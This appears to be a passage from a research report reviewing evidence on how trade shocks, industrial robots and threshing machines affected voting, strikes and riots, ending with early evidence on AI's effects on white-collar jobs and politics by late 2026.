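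Colantone and Stanig suggest that workers who once supported the left stopped believing governments would compensate them for lost jobs, and came to prefer parties that promised to keep imports out. In a summary of their article, they concluded that globalization might not last without redistribution to those it harms (Stanig and Colantone 2018). This interpretation is reasonable, but their regressions do not test whether the effect was smaller in countries with more generous benefits.

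In a survey of about 60,000 people, service and public-sector workers, whose jobs Chinese goods did not threaten directly, moved toward the radical right about as much as others in the same region. People seem to have reacted to their region's decline as well as their own losses. If the same holds for AI, a count of displaced workers would understate how many people change their votes.

The effect on Brexit was larger. *Global Competition and Brexit* (Colantone and Stanig, 2016) compared British regions by their exposure to Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with about two percentage points more support for leaving the European Union. A difference between regions does not translate directly into a national total, so this estimate does not show that imports decided the 2016 referendum, which Leave won with 51.9%. The relationship held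 across most groups of voters, but not among retired people. As in the United States, it was still visible years after the imports arrived.

### Disputes over the estimates

Exposed areas may have been changing politically for other reasons. Many American furniture and textile towns, for example, are in the South, which was becoming more Republican anyway. Autor and colleagues therefore control for region, occupations, age, race, education and the vote in two earlier presidential elections. With these controls, the estimated effect on the Republican presidential vote from 2000 to 2016 falls from 3.9 points per point of exposure to 1.7. The estimated effect on House seats grows instead, and becomes statistically significant only when areas are compared with others in the same part of the country. The controls are sensible, but because they change the estimates this much, differences between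 places that the study didn't measure might change them too.

The European estimates are steadier. Colantone and Stanig ran nine more versions of their analysis, each letting regions' political trends differ according to one earlier characteristic, such as the share of service jobs, skilled workers or immigrants. The effect on the radical right ranged from about 0.5 to 1.0 points and was statistically significant every time. Because each version accounted for only one of these characteristics, differences between regions in several of them at once could still bias the result.

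The estimated European effect is 0.7 points with the instrument and 0.2 without it. Colantone and Stanig attribute the gap to economic booms, which attract imports but also keep voters content, hiding part of the harm. This explanation is plausible, and they report similar results using China's exports to Canada, Japan, Australia and New Zealand as the instrument. Still, over two-thirds of the estimated effect depends on the instrument being valid.

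A shift-share study also contains less independent evidence than its number of places suggests. Two furniture towns a thousand miles apart have nearly the same exposure. If a slump in house building hurts both, their votes may move together for a reason unrelated to China. Autor and colleagues allow for links between places in the same commuting zone or congressional district, but not between distant towns with the same industries. Their confidence intervals may therefore be too narrow, and slightly wider ones would make several of the main results statistically insignificant. The problem could be bigger in the European study, which divides manufacturing into only 14 industry groups.

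The best reply to this objection is that studies of different countries agree. Besides the 15-country study, Autor and colleagues cite separate research on France and Germany, which found that the far right gained more in regions more exposed to trade with low-wage countries. Similar results for different outcomes within the United States are less reassuring, because an error in the exposure figures would affect them all.

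A 2016 paper by Yi Che and colleagues, which Autor and colleagues discuss, instead found that Democrats gained votes in US counties more exposed to Chinese imports, in congressional elections and apparently in presidential ones. The congressional findings conflict little, since Autor and colleagues also found a Republican gain only in seats, not in total votes. On the presidential findings, Autor and colleagues reply that Che's team studied an earlier period (1992 to 2008), included elections in which a sitting president was running, and reported a single estimate with many controls. These differences could explain why the two presidential results disagree, but they don't show which is right.

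Voters might also simply have punished the party in power, as other studies of trade and layoffs have found. This could explain the Republican gains of 2010 and 2016, when Barack Obama was president. It fits less well with 2008, when exposed counties shifted toward the Republican candidate even though the outgoing president, George W. Bush, was a Republican.

The broadest objection is that the radical right and Brexit owe more to culture, especially hostility to immigration, than to trade. In British data, Colantone and Stanig found that imports had little predictive power once they controlled for voters' attitudes to immigration. But they also found that exposure to imports was itself linked to more hostile attitudes, while the actual level of immigration in a region had no clear relationship with them. If the loss of industry turns people against immigrants, controlling for attitudes hides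 part of its effect on the vote.

That reply is good but not conclusive. The survey took place just before the referendum, and some people who had already decided to vote Leave may have adopted the campaign's views on immigration. Immigration itself may also have mattered in some places. In the published version of the study, Colantone and Stanig (2018) found more support for Leave where more immigrants had come from countries that had recently joined the EU, though not where overall immigration was higher. They have since examined the link between imports and attitudes across Western Europe in *The Economic Determinants of the “Cultural Backlash”*. In *The Surge of Economic Nationalism in Western Europe* (2019), they treat economic and cultural explanations as partly competing and partly complementary.

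The American results also suggest a mixture of economic and cultural causes. Economic loss alone does not explain why mostly white areas moved right while others moved left. But areas with similar populations also diverged according to which goods they made, so culture cannot be the whole explanation either. Autor and colleagues suggest that hardship may set groups against each other over shrinking public funds, or may make people identify more strongly with their own group. They could not distinguish between these two explanations with their data.

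### Votes but not unrest

These studies measured votes, turnout, donations, television audiences, survey answers and who won office, but none measured protests, strikes, riots or political violence. Autor and colleagues came closest to studying a protest movement when they looked at members of Congress with ties to the Tea Party. More exposed districts were nine percentage points more likely to elect one, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. There is evidence on strikes from China, where exports later slowed, but it concerns different workers under a different political system.

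The rise in American turnout suggests that, on balance, people in exposed areas did not withdraw from politics. It doesn't show whether voting replaced protest or accompanied it. To find out, researchers could match the same exposure figures to local counts of demonstrations and strikes.

Even the voting results may not carry over well to AI. Autor and colleagues think imports provoked a strong response partly because the losses were concentrated in particular towns and among men with little education. Earlier technological change also affected professionals in rich cities, not only factory workers. If AI displaces accountants and programmers scattered across large cities, few places may decline as visibly as a furniture town, and the political response could be weaker. It could also be as strong but spread evenly across the country, in which case a study that compares regions would miss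 most of it.

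## What industrial robots did to voting and participation

Industrial robots are programmable machines that weld, paint and assemble goods, and they spread quickly through rich countries from the mid-1990s. They resemble AI more closely than imports do, since a machine takes over the work and the employer often prospers. The economist Italo Colantone told Bocconi University that import competition led to the decline of entire industrial districts, whereas firms that adopt robots tend to succeed and create wealth that governments could redistribute. Studies of the China trade shock compare places, but this works less well for robots, because a factory that installs them may lay off welders and hire engineers in the same town, and the town's average may not show either change.

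### The job a person would have had

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voting in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They needed to measure how much robots had damaged each voter's prospects, and a person's current job is a poor guide to this. A man who loses his car plant job to a robot and becomes a cleaner looks safe, because few robots can do his new work. If he stays unemployed, he has no current job to measure. Looking at current jobs also misses people who would have joined the plant a generation earlier but never got the chance.

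The researchers therefore estimated which job each person would probably have had before robots spread. *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), an earlier working paper covering 14 countries, gives the formula:

exposure = growth in the country's robots × sum over all occupations of (person's chance of having that occupation × how easily machines can do it)

The chances come from labor surveys of the early 1990s, which the researchers used to estimate how age, gender, education and region predicted people's occupations in each country. They applied those patterns to about 100,000 voters in the European Social Survey. They measured robot growth over the two years before each election. Firms buy more robots in good times, so the researchers used robot growth in other countries as an instrument, as in the China studies.

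The table compares two invented residents of the same region in a country where the number of robots increases by 20% in two years. It includes only three occupations to keep it short.

| | How easily machines can do it | Man, 50, left school at 16 | Woman, 35, university degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being a machine operator | 0.9 | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of being a clerk | 0.6 | 20% | 20% |
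| Chance of being a professional | 0.1 | 30% | 75% |
| **Vulnerability** | | **0.60** | **0.24** |
| **Exposure (vulnerability × 20%)** | | **0.120** | **0.048** |

A regional measure would give them the same score, even though one is likely to lose from automation and the other is likely to gain. According to the working paper's main estimate, the man's higher exposure makes him about four percentage points more likely than the woman to vote for the radical right. His exposure score is the same whether he still works in the plant, cleans offices or has no job.

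### How much robots changed the vote

Bocconi University reports that, in the published study, people at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th. These parties averaged about 5% of the vote in the sample, so the effect is large. The gap between the most and least exposed people was just over three points in Lombardy in 2006, but up to 6.5 points in the North region of France in 2002, where exposure was much more unequal.

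The radical left gained too, but the effect was a third as strong, according to Inkstick Media's *The Italian Job*. The working paper grouped parties differently and found that exposure reduced support for the pro-trade left and the free-market right. People may have turned to the right partly because they blame immigrants for what machines do. In an experiment the working paper cites, participants chose to lay off more immigrants when the layoffs were due to automation than when they were due to a general restructuring. Piero Stanig, one of the researchers, also suspects that the decline of labor unions played a part (Dolan, 2022, *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*).

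The biggest doubt is whether the exposure measure captures the effect of robots or of education. Less educated men score higher in every country where robots are spreading, and they may favor the radical right for reasons unrelated to work. The working paper's main estimates do not control for education separately, because it is already part of the exposure score. When the researchers added controls for social class, basic values and attitudes to gay rights, the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure fell from 2.8 points to 2.1. It is reassuring that most of the effect remains, but these controls may not capture all of education's influence on political views. A stricter test would be whether the gap between more and less educated voters widens when robots arrive faster.

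The estimate also depends on who judges how easily machines can do a job. The 2.8-point estimate uses scores that Carl Frey and Michael Osborne based on expert opinion and job tasks. When the researchers instead used workers' own views of how technology affects the number of jobs, the effect fell to 1.3 points. Both estimates are statistically significant, but a forecaster would have to choose between them. Forecasters face the same problem with indices of AI exposure.

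Converting votes per robot into votes per lost job is even harder. The working paper also compared regions, using the same shift-share approach as the China studies. An increase of one standard deviation in robots, or about 22 per 100,000 workers over two years, raised the radical right's vote share by 1.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 3.4). In the United States, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that each extra robot reduced local employment by about six workers. If that held in Europe, 22 more robots per 100,000 workers would eliminate about 130 jobs, or 0.13%. A forecaster who scaled this up proportionally would predict that losing 10% of jobs to AI would add well over 100 points to the radical right's vote share, which is impossible.

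The American figure may not apply to Europe. In Germany, for example, new service jobs made up for the factory jobs that robots eliminated. But the calculation also suggests that most people who changed their vote had not lost a job to a robot. They may have feared losing one, or found that good jobs had become scarce.

### The 2016 election and the winners from computers

Robots appear to have helped Donald Trump as well. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) found more support for Trump in local job markets with greater exposure to robots, even after accounting for trade and offshoring. They calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if exposure to robots had not grown in the years just before the election.

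Autor and colleagues named the same three states in their calculation about Chinese imports. Both calculations could be right because the margins there were so narrow. The calculations are therefore better evidence of how close the election was than of how much robots or imports mattered relative to other factors.

New technology can also increase support for established parties. Anelli and colleagues describe a 2018 study of computerization in Britain by Gallego and colleagues, which found that educated workers in industries that used a lot of information technology became more likely to vote Conservative and less likely to vote Labour. Workers who lost out were more likely to support UKIP, a populist party that campaigned to leave the European Union, but the researchers had too little data to generalize about them. A forecast that counts only displaced workers would miss the workers who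 benefit, whose votes could offset part of the swing against established parties.

### Withdrawal from politics

Other exposed workers seem to take less part in politics. *Engaged Robots, and Disengaged Workers*, a conference draft by the political scientist Valentina González-Rostani (2022), used the European Social Survey for 23 countries from 2002 to 2018. People in jobs at higher risk of automation were:

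- about 7 percentage points less likely to feel close to a political party
- about 6 points less likely to vote in national elections
- about 2 points less likely to have joined a lawful demonstration in the past year.

The last figure is small in absolute terms but large relative to the share of people who demonstrate. If 8% of people in safer jobs demonstrate in a given year, a drop of two percentage points is a reduction of a quarter.

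González-Rostani's statistical model gives each country its own starting level, which matters because about 70% of Danes feel close to a party, compared with about 30% of Poles. The model also accounts for characteristics such as age, education, union membership and unemployment. But unlike Anelli and colleagues, González-Rostani measured exposure by occupation and had no instrumental variable. People who choose routine jobs may have been less interested in politics to begin with, so the results are weaker evidence of cause and effect.

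Exposure mattered less for people with higher incomes and in countries with strong unions. González-Rostani argues that political activity takes time and money, which richer people have more of, and that unions provide information, organization and some protection from insecurity. The published version, *Engaged robots, disengaged workers* (Gonzalez-Rostani, 2024, *Economics and Politics*), reports the same pattern for party attachment, voting, protest, income and unions. Its library record lists a different survey, covering 1995 to 2016, so its estimates may differ from the draft's.

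### Whether the findings conflict

Industrial robots may both strengthen the radical right and make people less likely to vote. These findings don't conflict, because the two studies measured different things. Anelli and colleagues looked at which party people chose, using only those who had voted for one, while González-Rostani looked at whether people voted at all.

Suppose 80% of less exposed people vote, and 5% of those voters choose the radical right. If more exposed people differ by the amounts in the two studies, 74% of them vote and 8.5% of those voters choose the radical right. For every 1,000 people, this gives:

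| | Less exposed | More exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for the radical right | 40 | 63 |
| Vote for another party | 760 | 677 |
| Do not vote | 200 | 260 |

Both the radical right and the nonvoters gain at the expense of the other parties. González-Rostani suggests that populists may have risen partly because mainstream voters stayed home. In this example, that effect is small. If all 60 people who stopped voting had supported other parties and nobody had switched, the radical right would have 40 of 740 votes, or 5.4%. Lower turnout would then explain only 0.4 points of the 3.5-point rise, and people who changed their vote would have to account for the rest.

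How people respond politically may depend on whether they still have something to lose. Jacobs, Tasin and Mannan (2024), in *Does automation increase support for the far right?*, describe research by Thomas Kurer on workers in Germany, Switzerland and Britain. Those who kept their routine jobs were more likely to vote for the populist right. Those who lost or left such jobs leaned left but were 6% to 15% more likely to abstain. The Institute for the Future of Work similarly reports that the radical right wins over people who are just about managing and fear decline, while people in hardship become apathetic.

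These findings partly conflict. The people in González-Rostani's exposed group mostly still have routine jobs, and Kurer would expect them to turn to the populist right. They could do that and still vote less overall if some become angry and others give up. Anelli and colleagues found signs of both reactions, since exposed people were less satisfied with their government and with democracy and felt less able to influence politics. The American evidence on Chinese imports is harder to reconcile with withdrawal, because turnout rose in the more exposed areas.

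### Forecasts of protest

In the European studies, exposure to automation was associated with more votes for the radical right but fewer people at demonstrations. A forecaster who assumed that the two rise together would have wrongly predicted more protest.

AI could affect protest differently from robots. González-Rostani draws on a study by Kurer and colleagues, which found that people protest less when they have been badly off for a long time but become more politically active when their situation gets worse. Robots spread over two decades, so she expects the discouraging effect of long-term hardship to dominate. AI could displace workers within a few years, in which case the sudden loss might matter more and protest could rise, at least at first. A forecast therefore needs to include how fast displacement happens as well as how many workers it affects.

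A country can have serious unrest even if average participation falls. Suppose it has two million exposed workers and each becomes two percentage points less likely to demonstrate over a year. There would be 40,000 fewer demonstrators that year, but a well-organized union could bring as many people into the capital in one afternoon. The survey question also covers only lawful demonstrations, so the results don't show whether exposed workers were more or less likely to strike or riot.

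Finally, AI threatens different workers than industrial robots did. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) found a strong negative relationship between robot and AI exposure across American occupations. Jobs exposed to robots tend to be physical, pay less and require less education, while generative AI overlaps most with cognitive and creative work. The two kinds of exposure are also concentrated in different places. If higher incomes protect people from political withdrawal, displaced accountants may be more likely to stay politically active than displaced welders were. But many of the workers AI threatens gained from earlier computers, and the robot studies cannot show how they would react to losing that advantage.

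## When job-destroying shocks led to riots and strikes

The clearest evidence that a machine can cause riots comes from the English countryside. Between 1830 and 1832, farm laborers and village craftsmen set fires, looted, smashed machines and attacked local officials in more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. They sent farmers threatening letters signed by a mythical leader, Captain Swing. Threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks, were among their main targets, and they attacked 514 of them in the second half of 1830 alone.

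In winter, when there was little other work, laborers had earned up to half of their income by threshing by hand. Horse-powered threshing machines made each worker about five times as productive, and water-powered ones about ten times. Early machines were expensive and often broke down, but farmers bought more machines after 1810 as prices fell.

### Threshing machines and riots

In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether the riots happened where the threshing machines were. Nobody had kept a list of the machines, so they searched nearly 119,000 issues of 60 regional newspapers for "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements, either for farms that came with a machine or from manufacturers naming their customers. They added machines mentioned in farming surveys and compared 9,674 parishes, the small districts that ran local affairs.

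The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one. After the researchers accounted for factors including population density, the share of farm workers and the distance to the first riot, each recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots. The average parish had 0.31 riots.

This comparison could hide part of the effect, because farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrumental variable. Heavy, clay-rich soil in Britain was bad for wheat, the only grain that early machines could thresh at a profit. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines and about half as many riots as parishes with no heavy soil. Soil type had no clear relationship with poor relief, population density, the total share of land under cereals, or unrest before 1830.

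The estimate using the instrument is about 6.4 additional riots per machine, at least 16 times the simple estimate. Much of the gap probably arises because the data omit many machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned machines in only 36 of these. An instrument does not correct for this undercount. If newspapers recorded one machine in nine everywhere, the estimated effect of each recorded machine would include the riots caused by all nine, and the actual effect would be about 0.7 riots per machine.

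Even then, the estimate attributes too many riots to machines. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, so the estimate implies 0.062 × 6.4 = 0.40 machine-caused riots per parish, more than the 0.31 that took place. The effect was probably strongest in the big wheat-growing parishes, where soil determined whether farmers bought a machine. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.2 to 9.5. The lower end would attribute nearly two-thirds of the riots to machines, while the simple estimate would attribute less than a tenth. The evidence that machines caused riots is therefore much better than the evidence on how many.

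Soil might also have affected the riots through the harvest. The 1830 harvest was poor, and parishes that depended on wheat may have suffered more from it, whether or not they had machines. An earlier working paper, *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini, 2017), last revised in 2019, tests for this kind of problem. The machines' effect remains statistically significant unless soil's direct effect on riots makes up at least about three-quarters of the total link between soil and riots. That would be a fairly large direct effect, though a bad enough harvest might have produced it.

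The rise in unemployment associated with the machines looks surprisingly small. In 1834, unemployment was 7.6 percentage points higher in winter than in summer where machines had spread, and 5.5 points higher elsewhere. (The published article calls these figures winter unemployment rates, but its table puts average winter unemployment at 12.8%.) The difference of about two points may understate the harm to laborers, since rioters had destroyed hundreds of machines by then. It also leaves out laborers who still had some work but earned less. A forecaster who watched only the unemployment rate could therefore have missed most of what made unrest likely in 1830.

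### Nearby factories and lost common land

Machines were less likely to lead to riots where laborers could find other work. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes by their distance to the nearest of 15 manufacturing centers. In the closer half, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the more distant half. They explain this with the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" and "voice". People whose situation gets worse can leave (exit) or protest (voice), and laborers near a manufacturing center could leave.

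The link was much stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, turning it into private fields. Many laborers had kept a cow or a few sheep on the commons. After enclosure, they depended almost entirely on wages, so losing their winter work to a machine left them with very little.

These two findings are less reliable than the main one. The soil instrument is too weak to use on half the parishes at a time, so both findings are simple correlations. Parishes near factories may have been calmer for other reasons, for example because farmers there already had to pay more to keep their workers.

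Machines do not explain why the riots broke out in August 1830 rather than five years earlier. News of revolutions in France and Belgium, wet weather and the bad harvest may have contributed. Voth told the American Economic Association that the riots were like a wildfire, where the question is why the forest was dry, since someone will always throw a match.

The government sent in the army, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The working paper suggests the rioters still got some of what they wanted. Over the next two decades, parishes at the average distance from the nearest smashed machine, 32 kilometers, adopted 42% more threshing and mowing machines than parishes where rioters had smashed one. Those farther parishes also had a third more inventors who registered patents in the ten years after the riots.

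The published article leaves these results out, and there are reasons to doubt them. They don't use an instrumental variable, and the machine count again comes from newspaper advertisements. A farmer whose neighbor had just lost a machine to a mob had good reason not to advertise his own. If the results are right, though, unrest can slow the displacement that caused it. A forecast that predicts unrest from a fixed amount of AI displacement would miss this feedback.

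### Strikes during China's export slowdown

China's exports grew by about 18% a year from 1992 to 2008, but its manufacturing exports grew by only 3.6% a year between 2013 and 2015. *The Political Economy Consequences of China's Export Slowdown* (Campante, Chor and Li, 2023) used this slowdown to study how an authoritarian government handles unrest over lost work. The paper counted strikes, unlike the Western studies of the China trade shock.

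The Chinese government publishes no strike statistics, so the researchers relied on the China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong nonprofit that collected reports of strikes and worker protests from social media and the news. It recorded 5,156 incidents from 2012 to 2015, about 60% of them over unpaid wages. In one case in 2015, several hundred workers marched through the city of Dongguan after their clothing factory closed overnight and the manager disappeared.

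Their shift-share design combined each prefecture's earlier mix of exports with the change in world trade in each product, leaving out China's own trade. (A prefecture is an administrative area, typically with about three million people.)

Chinese prefectures whose exports fell by an extra $841 per worker, or one standard deviation, had more strikes. *How China's Political System Responds to Social Unrest in Economic Slowdowns*, a summary from the Stanford research center SCCEI, puts the increase at 16% of the median strike rate. The 2019 working paper by Campante, Chor and Li gives a larger estimate of 0.27 more incidents per million people of working age, or 28% of the median. Even at the larger estimate, a prefecture with three million people of working age would have less than one extra strike a year.

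Reporting could have inflated the result if journalists and activists paid more attention to places in trouble. The working paper checks this by comparing the nonprofit's count with official records of labor disputes. The ratio of the nonprofit's count to the official count did not rise where exports fell more. That is reassuring, but the check is rough because the official records exist only for whole provinces.

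Most of the effect came from firms that stopped exporting altogether, so the result may not apply to AI. Many of the Chinese strikers had worked for weeks without pay for a failing employer. A bank that replaces its clerks with AI is usually profitable and can afford severance pay. Its clerks may be just as angry, but their grievance is different, and the bank can settle it with money.

The working paper also finds that the shock increased strikes less where local governments already spent more on public security and where the state employed more of the workforce. The effect was stronger where more residents were migrants, who have limited access to benefits in the places where they work, and where more residents had been to college. The researchers warn against reading these differences as causal. The link with college education is still relevant to AI, which threatens educated workers more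 than earlier machines did.

According to SCCEI, local governments responded to the same one-standard-deviation shock by raising public security spending by 2% and social spending by 1.7%. The shock also made Beijing more likely to move the prefecture's party secretary, the top local official, to another post of the same rank. The chance of such a move rose by 7.6 percentage points, from an average of 16.3%. Secretaries were more likely to be moved if strikes in their prefecture had risen more than in others with similar export losses, so the central government apparently judged them on how they handled the shock.

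Campante and Chor write on the ProMarket blog that Chinese citizens respond to trade losses much as Americans do, by expressing dissatisfaction, but can't do so through elections. These studies can't show that the same shock produces votes in a democracy and strikes in an autocracy, because the American data don't include strikes and China has no national vote. The Chinese figures also reflect officials' efforts to keep strikes down, so the same shock might have caused more strikes under a less watchful government.

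### Robots and strikes in China

A forecaster of unrest over AI needs to know how a modern labor-saving technology affects strikes, and *Is an Army of Robots Marching on Chinese Jobs?* (Giuntella and Wang, 2019) comes closest to measuring this. It too uses a shift-share design, with the spread of robots in nine European countries as the instrument.

They report that a one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure raised the rate of strikes and protests by 0.3 standard deviations, and the rate of layoff-related ones by 0.6. Their strike data also come from the China Labour Bulletin. Most of the paper compares cities, but the strike estimates compare 31 provinces over six years (2011 to 2016), which gives at most 186 observations. The researchers urge caution because the strike data are noisy.

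The export slowdown is a bigger problem because it happened in the same years and affected some of the same places. Dongguan, for example, was one of the two cities most exposed to robots and also one of those that lost the most from weak exports, so either could have caused strikes there. Giuntella and Wang describe checks for a related problem, foreign companies moving production out of China, but only for their estimates of jobs and wages.

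The journal version, *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2024), does not include the strike result. It reports only on work, pay, training and retirement, and lists the political consequences of automation among the questions for future research. Giuntella, Lu and Wang don't explain the omission. They may have dropped the result because it was weak, or because it did not fit a shorter article about how individual workers adjust. Either way, the 0.3 figure is a preliminary finding, and a forecast shouldn't depend on it.

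The published version does report how workers coped. A one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure made people 5.4 percentage points less likely to have a job. Those who kept working earned about 8% less per hour but worked 8% more hours, so their yearly earnings did not clearly change. Younger workers were more likely to take technical training, and some older ones retired early. These are forms of exit, in Hirschman's sense, and a dataset of strikes does not record them.

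### Job loss and violence in Mexico

Violence after job losses is not always political. Melissa Dell, Benjamin Feigenberg and Kensuke Teshima (2019) found in *The Violent Consequences of Trade-Induced Worker Displacement in Mexico* that factory job losses caused by Chinese competition increased cocaine trafficking and violence in Mexican towns, especially where drug-trafficking organizations already operated.

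They argue that a man who loses a factory job gives up less by working for a gang, and that such work is easy to find where a gang already operates. In their account, cheaper recruits make the local drug trade more profitable, so rival gangs fight over it. The effect was stronger where the job losses fell mainly on low-skilled men.

This is not unrest as defined here, because the traffickers were not making collective demands. But it shows that what displaced workers do depends heavily on which organizations are there to recruit them. A strong union may lead them into a strike, a populist party may win their votes, and a cartel may hire them. Unemployed paralegals seem unlikely to join cartels, though some people with technical skills might turn to online fraud.

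### Comparing the conditions

| | England, 1830–32 | China, exports | China, robots | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | Threshing machines | Weak foreign demand | Industrial robots | Chinese competition |
| Response | Riots, arson, machine breaking | Strikes | Strikes and protests | Drug trafficking and violence |
| Size | Riot risk of 26.1% with machines, 13.6% without | Strikes up by 16% of the median per standard deviation | Up 0.3 standard deviations (not in the published version) | Largest where gangs already operated |
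| Could workers vote out the government? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Other work | Factories, if close enough | State employers cushioned some losses | Longer hours, retraining, early retirement | Crime |
| Policing | Few police outside London; the army ended the riots | Arrests in about 27% of recorded incidents | As for exports | Weak against armed gangs |
| Welfare | Parish relief for local residents | Limited for migrants | As for exports | No national unemployment insurance |

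With only four cases that differ in so many ways, nobody can calculate how much each condition matters. The table is more useful as a list of conditions to check in a particular country.

The most obvious difference between the first three cases and a rich democracy today is the right to vote. English farm laborers didn't have it, and most would not get it until 1884. In Western countries, Chinese imports and robots changed how people voted, which fits the idea that elections give people another way to express discontent. But elections don't prevent all unrest. British miners could vote when they went on strike in 1984, and so could the Yellow Vests when they protested in 2018.

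Welfare's effect on unrest is hard to judge. England had poor relief in 1830, and it did not prevent the riots. Caprettini and Voth lacked the data to test whether relief made the riots more or less severe. Parishes had to support their own residents but not newcomers, which discouraged laborers from moving to find work. Chinese migrants similarly had limited access to benefits where they worked. Most rich democracies spend far more on welfare and let people keep much of their support when they move within the country. But they often cap unemployment benefits, so a well-paid analyst who loses her job to AI may lose a larger share of her income than a warehouse worker would.

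Police in rich democracies can contain most riots, but they have to allow lawful marches and strikes. Forecasters should therefore expect policing to reduce violence more than it reduces protest.

The availability of other work is probably the condition that matters most for AI, and the hardest to predict. A laborer displaced by a threshing machine could get a job in a cotton mill, but AI may take over many kinds of office work within a few years.

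Caprettini and Voth also describe how the threshing machine differed from most later technology. It quickly removed the main source of winter income for the largest group of workers in most English counties, and it created no new skilled jobs, since horses, women and boys could run it. Computers and industrial robots displaced workers more slowly and often raised demand for skilled workers. Nobody knows yet which pattern AI will follow, but a government could track these features well before any riots began.

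### Shocks that led to no unrest

Researchers studied Captain Swing because it involved riots. Far fewer have asked why no riots followed when automatic switching replaced telephone operators. Caprettini and Voth acknowledge that social unrest over technological unemployment "has so far been a rare event".

This selection does not undermine the comparison of parishes, because the data include parishes with and without machines in the same country over the same period. But that period was a national wave of riots. Even parishes with no recorded machine had a 13.6% chance of a riot in 1830–32, which would have been extraordinary in normal times. The comparison therefore shows where riots were more likely once the wave had begun, but not how often a new machine sets off such a wave.

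Farmers bought threshing machines in growing numbers during the two decades before 1830. Yet for the whole period from 1758 to 1829, Caprettini and Voth found only 610 cases of arson and 69 attacks on machines. Their newspaper search surely missed some. An observer in 1825 who knew where every machine stood, and how machines and riots would later be related, would have wrongly predicted unrest that year.

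Research on the China trade shock in the United States has a different gap. The voting studies did not count protests, although the wider research covers even drug deaths and children in poor single-parent households, according to Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*. The shock may have had no effect on protests, or nobody may have looked for one. A forecaster could be wrong either to treat the missing studies as evidence of calm or to rely only on the published cases of unrest.

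A fairer sample would start with the shocks instead of the riots. Researchers could list every technology or trade shock that eliminated, say, a tenth of the jobs in a large occupation within ten years, such as the mechanical cotton picker, the shipping container and the automatic telephone exchange. They could then record whether riots, strikes, migration or little reaction followed each one. The share followed by unrest would be a base rate, which no existing study provides.

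## How AI exposure has affected politics so far

By late 2026, AI had begun to change who gets hired in the United States, but it had not caused mass layoffs. Researchers have therefore had few displaced workers to study. Most studies of AI's political effects compare people or places that are more exposed to AI with those that are less exposed, and their results conflict.

### Jobs in late 2026

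In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. They estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. A chart in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) shows the actual number as about 31.9 million, which is about 4.5% below that trend.

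White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Employers would have had to add 800,000 white-collar jobs over that period to keep up with the old trend, so white-collar employment is now about 1.5 million below it.

The researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole gap. Interest rates rose, and many firms cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The estimate also assumes the old trend would otherwise have continued, which nobody can check. A comparison across industries does point toward AI. In the year to June 2026, entry-level jobs' share of postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. But software firms, for example, both use a lot of AI and hired heavily during the pandemic, so this comparison doesn't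 fully separate the two causes.

Companies that sell AI have a stake in this research. Boak (2026) reported in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that RAISE US's partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. The group's chief executive, former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, warned of "a certain level of unemployment that could destabilize our country and our democracy" but, like Jamie Dimon, did not say what that level would be.

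Payroll records show more clearly who is affected. The 19% employment gap for young workers cited earlier comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), which used data on millions of American workers through June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. If jobs for the less exposed group had grown by 10%, for example, jobs for the exposed group would have fallen by 11%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The researchers call these results descriptive, not causal. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

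Evidence on unemployment is mixed. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. This was because people took longer to find new jobs, not because more of them were leaving or losing old ones. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when the count included people outside the official measure who said they wanted a job.

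These findings could all be right, because a graduate who can't find work as a junior analyst and takes a restaurant job instead lowers employment in the exposed occupation without adding to unemployment.

### Four ways to measure exposure

Studies of AI and politics measure exposure in at least four ways, and a place can score high on one measure and low on another.

The most common way to measure a job's exposure to AI is to compare its tasks with what AI can do. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) uses an index of this kind by Eloundou and colleagues. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality. A task counts fully if GPT-4 could save that much time alone, and half if it would need extra software. If four of an occupation's ten equally important tasks count fully and four count half, its score is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4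 = 0.6.

A second approach uses patents to identify what AI can do and matches those capabilities to the tasks in each job. Many patented inventions, however, are never used in a workplace.

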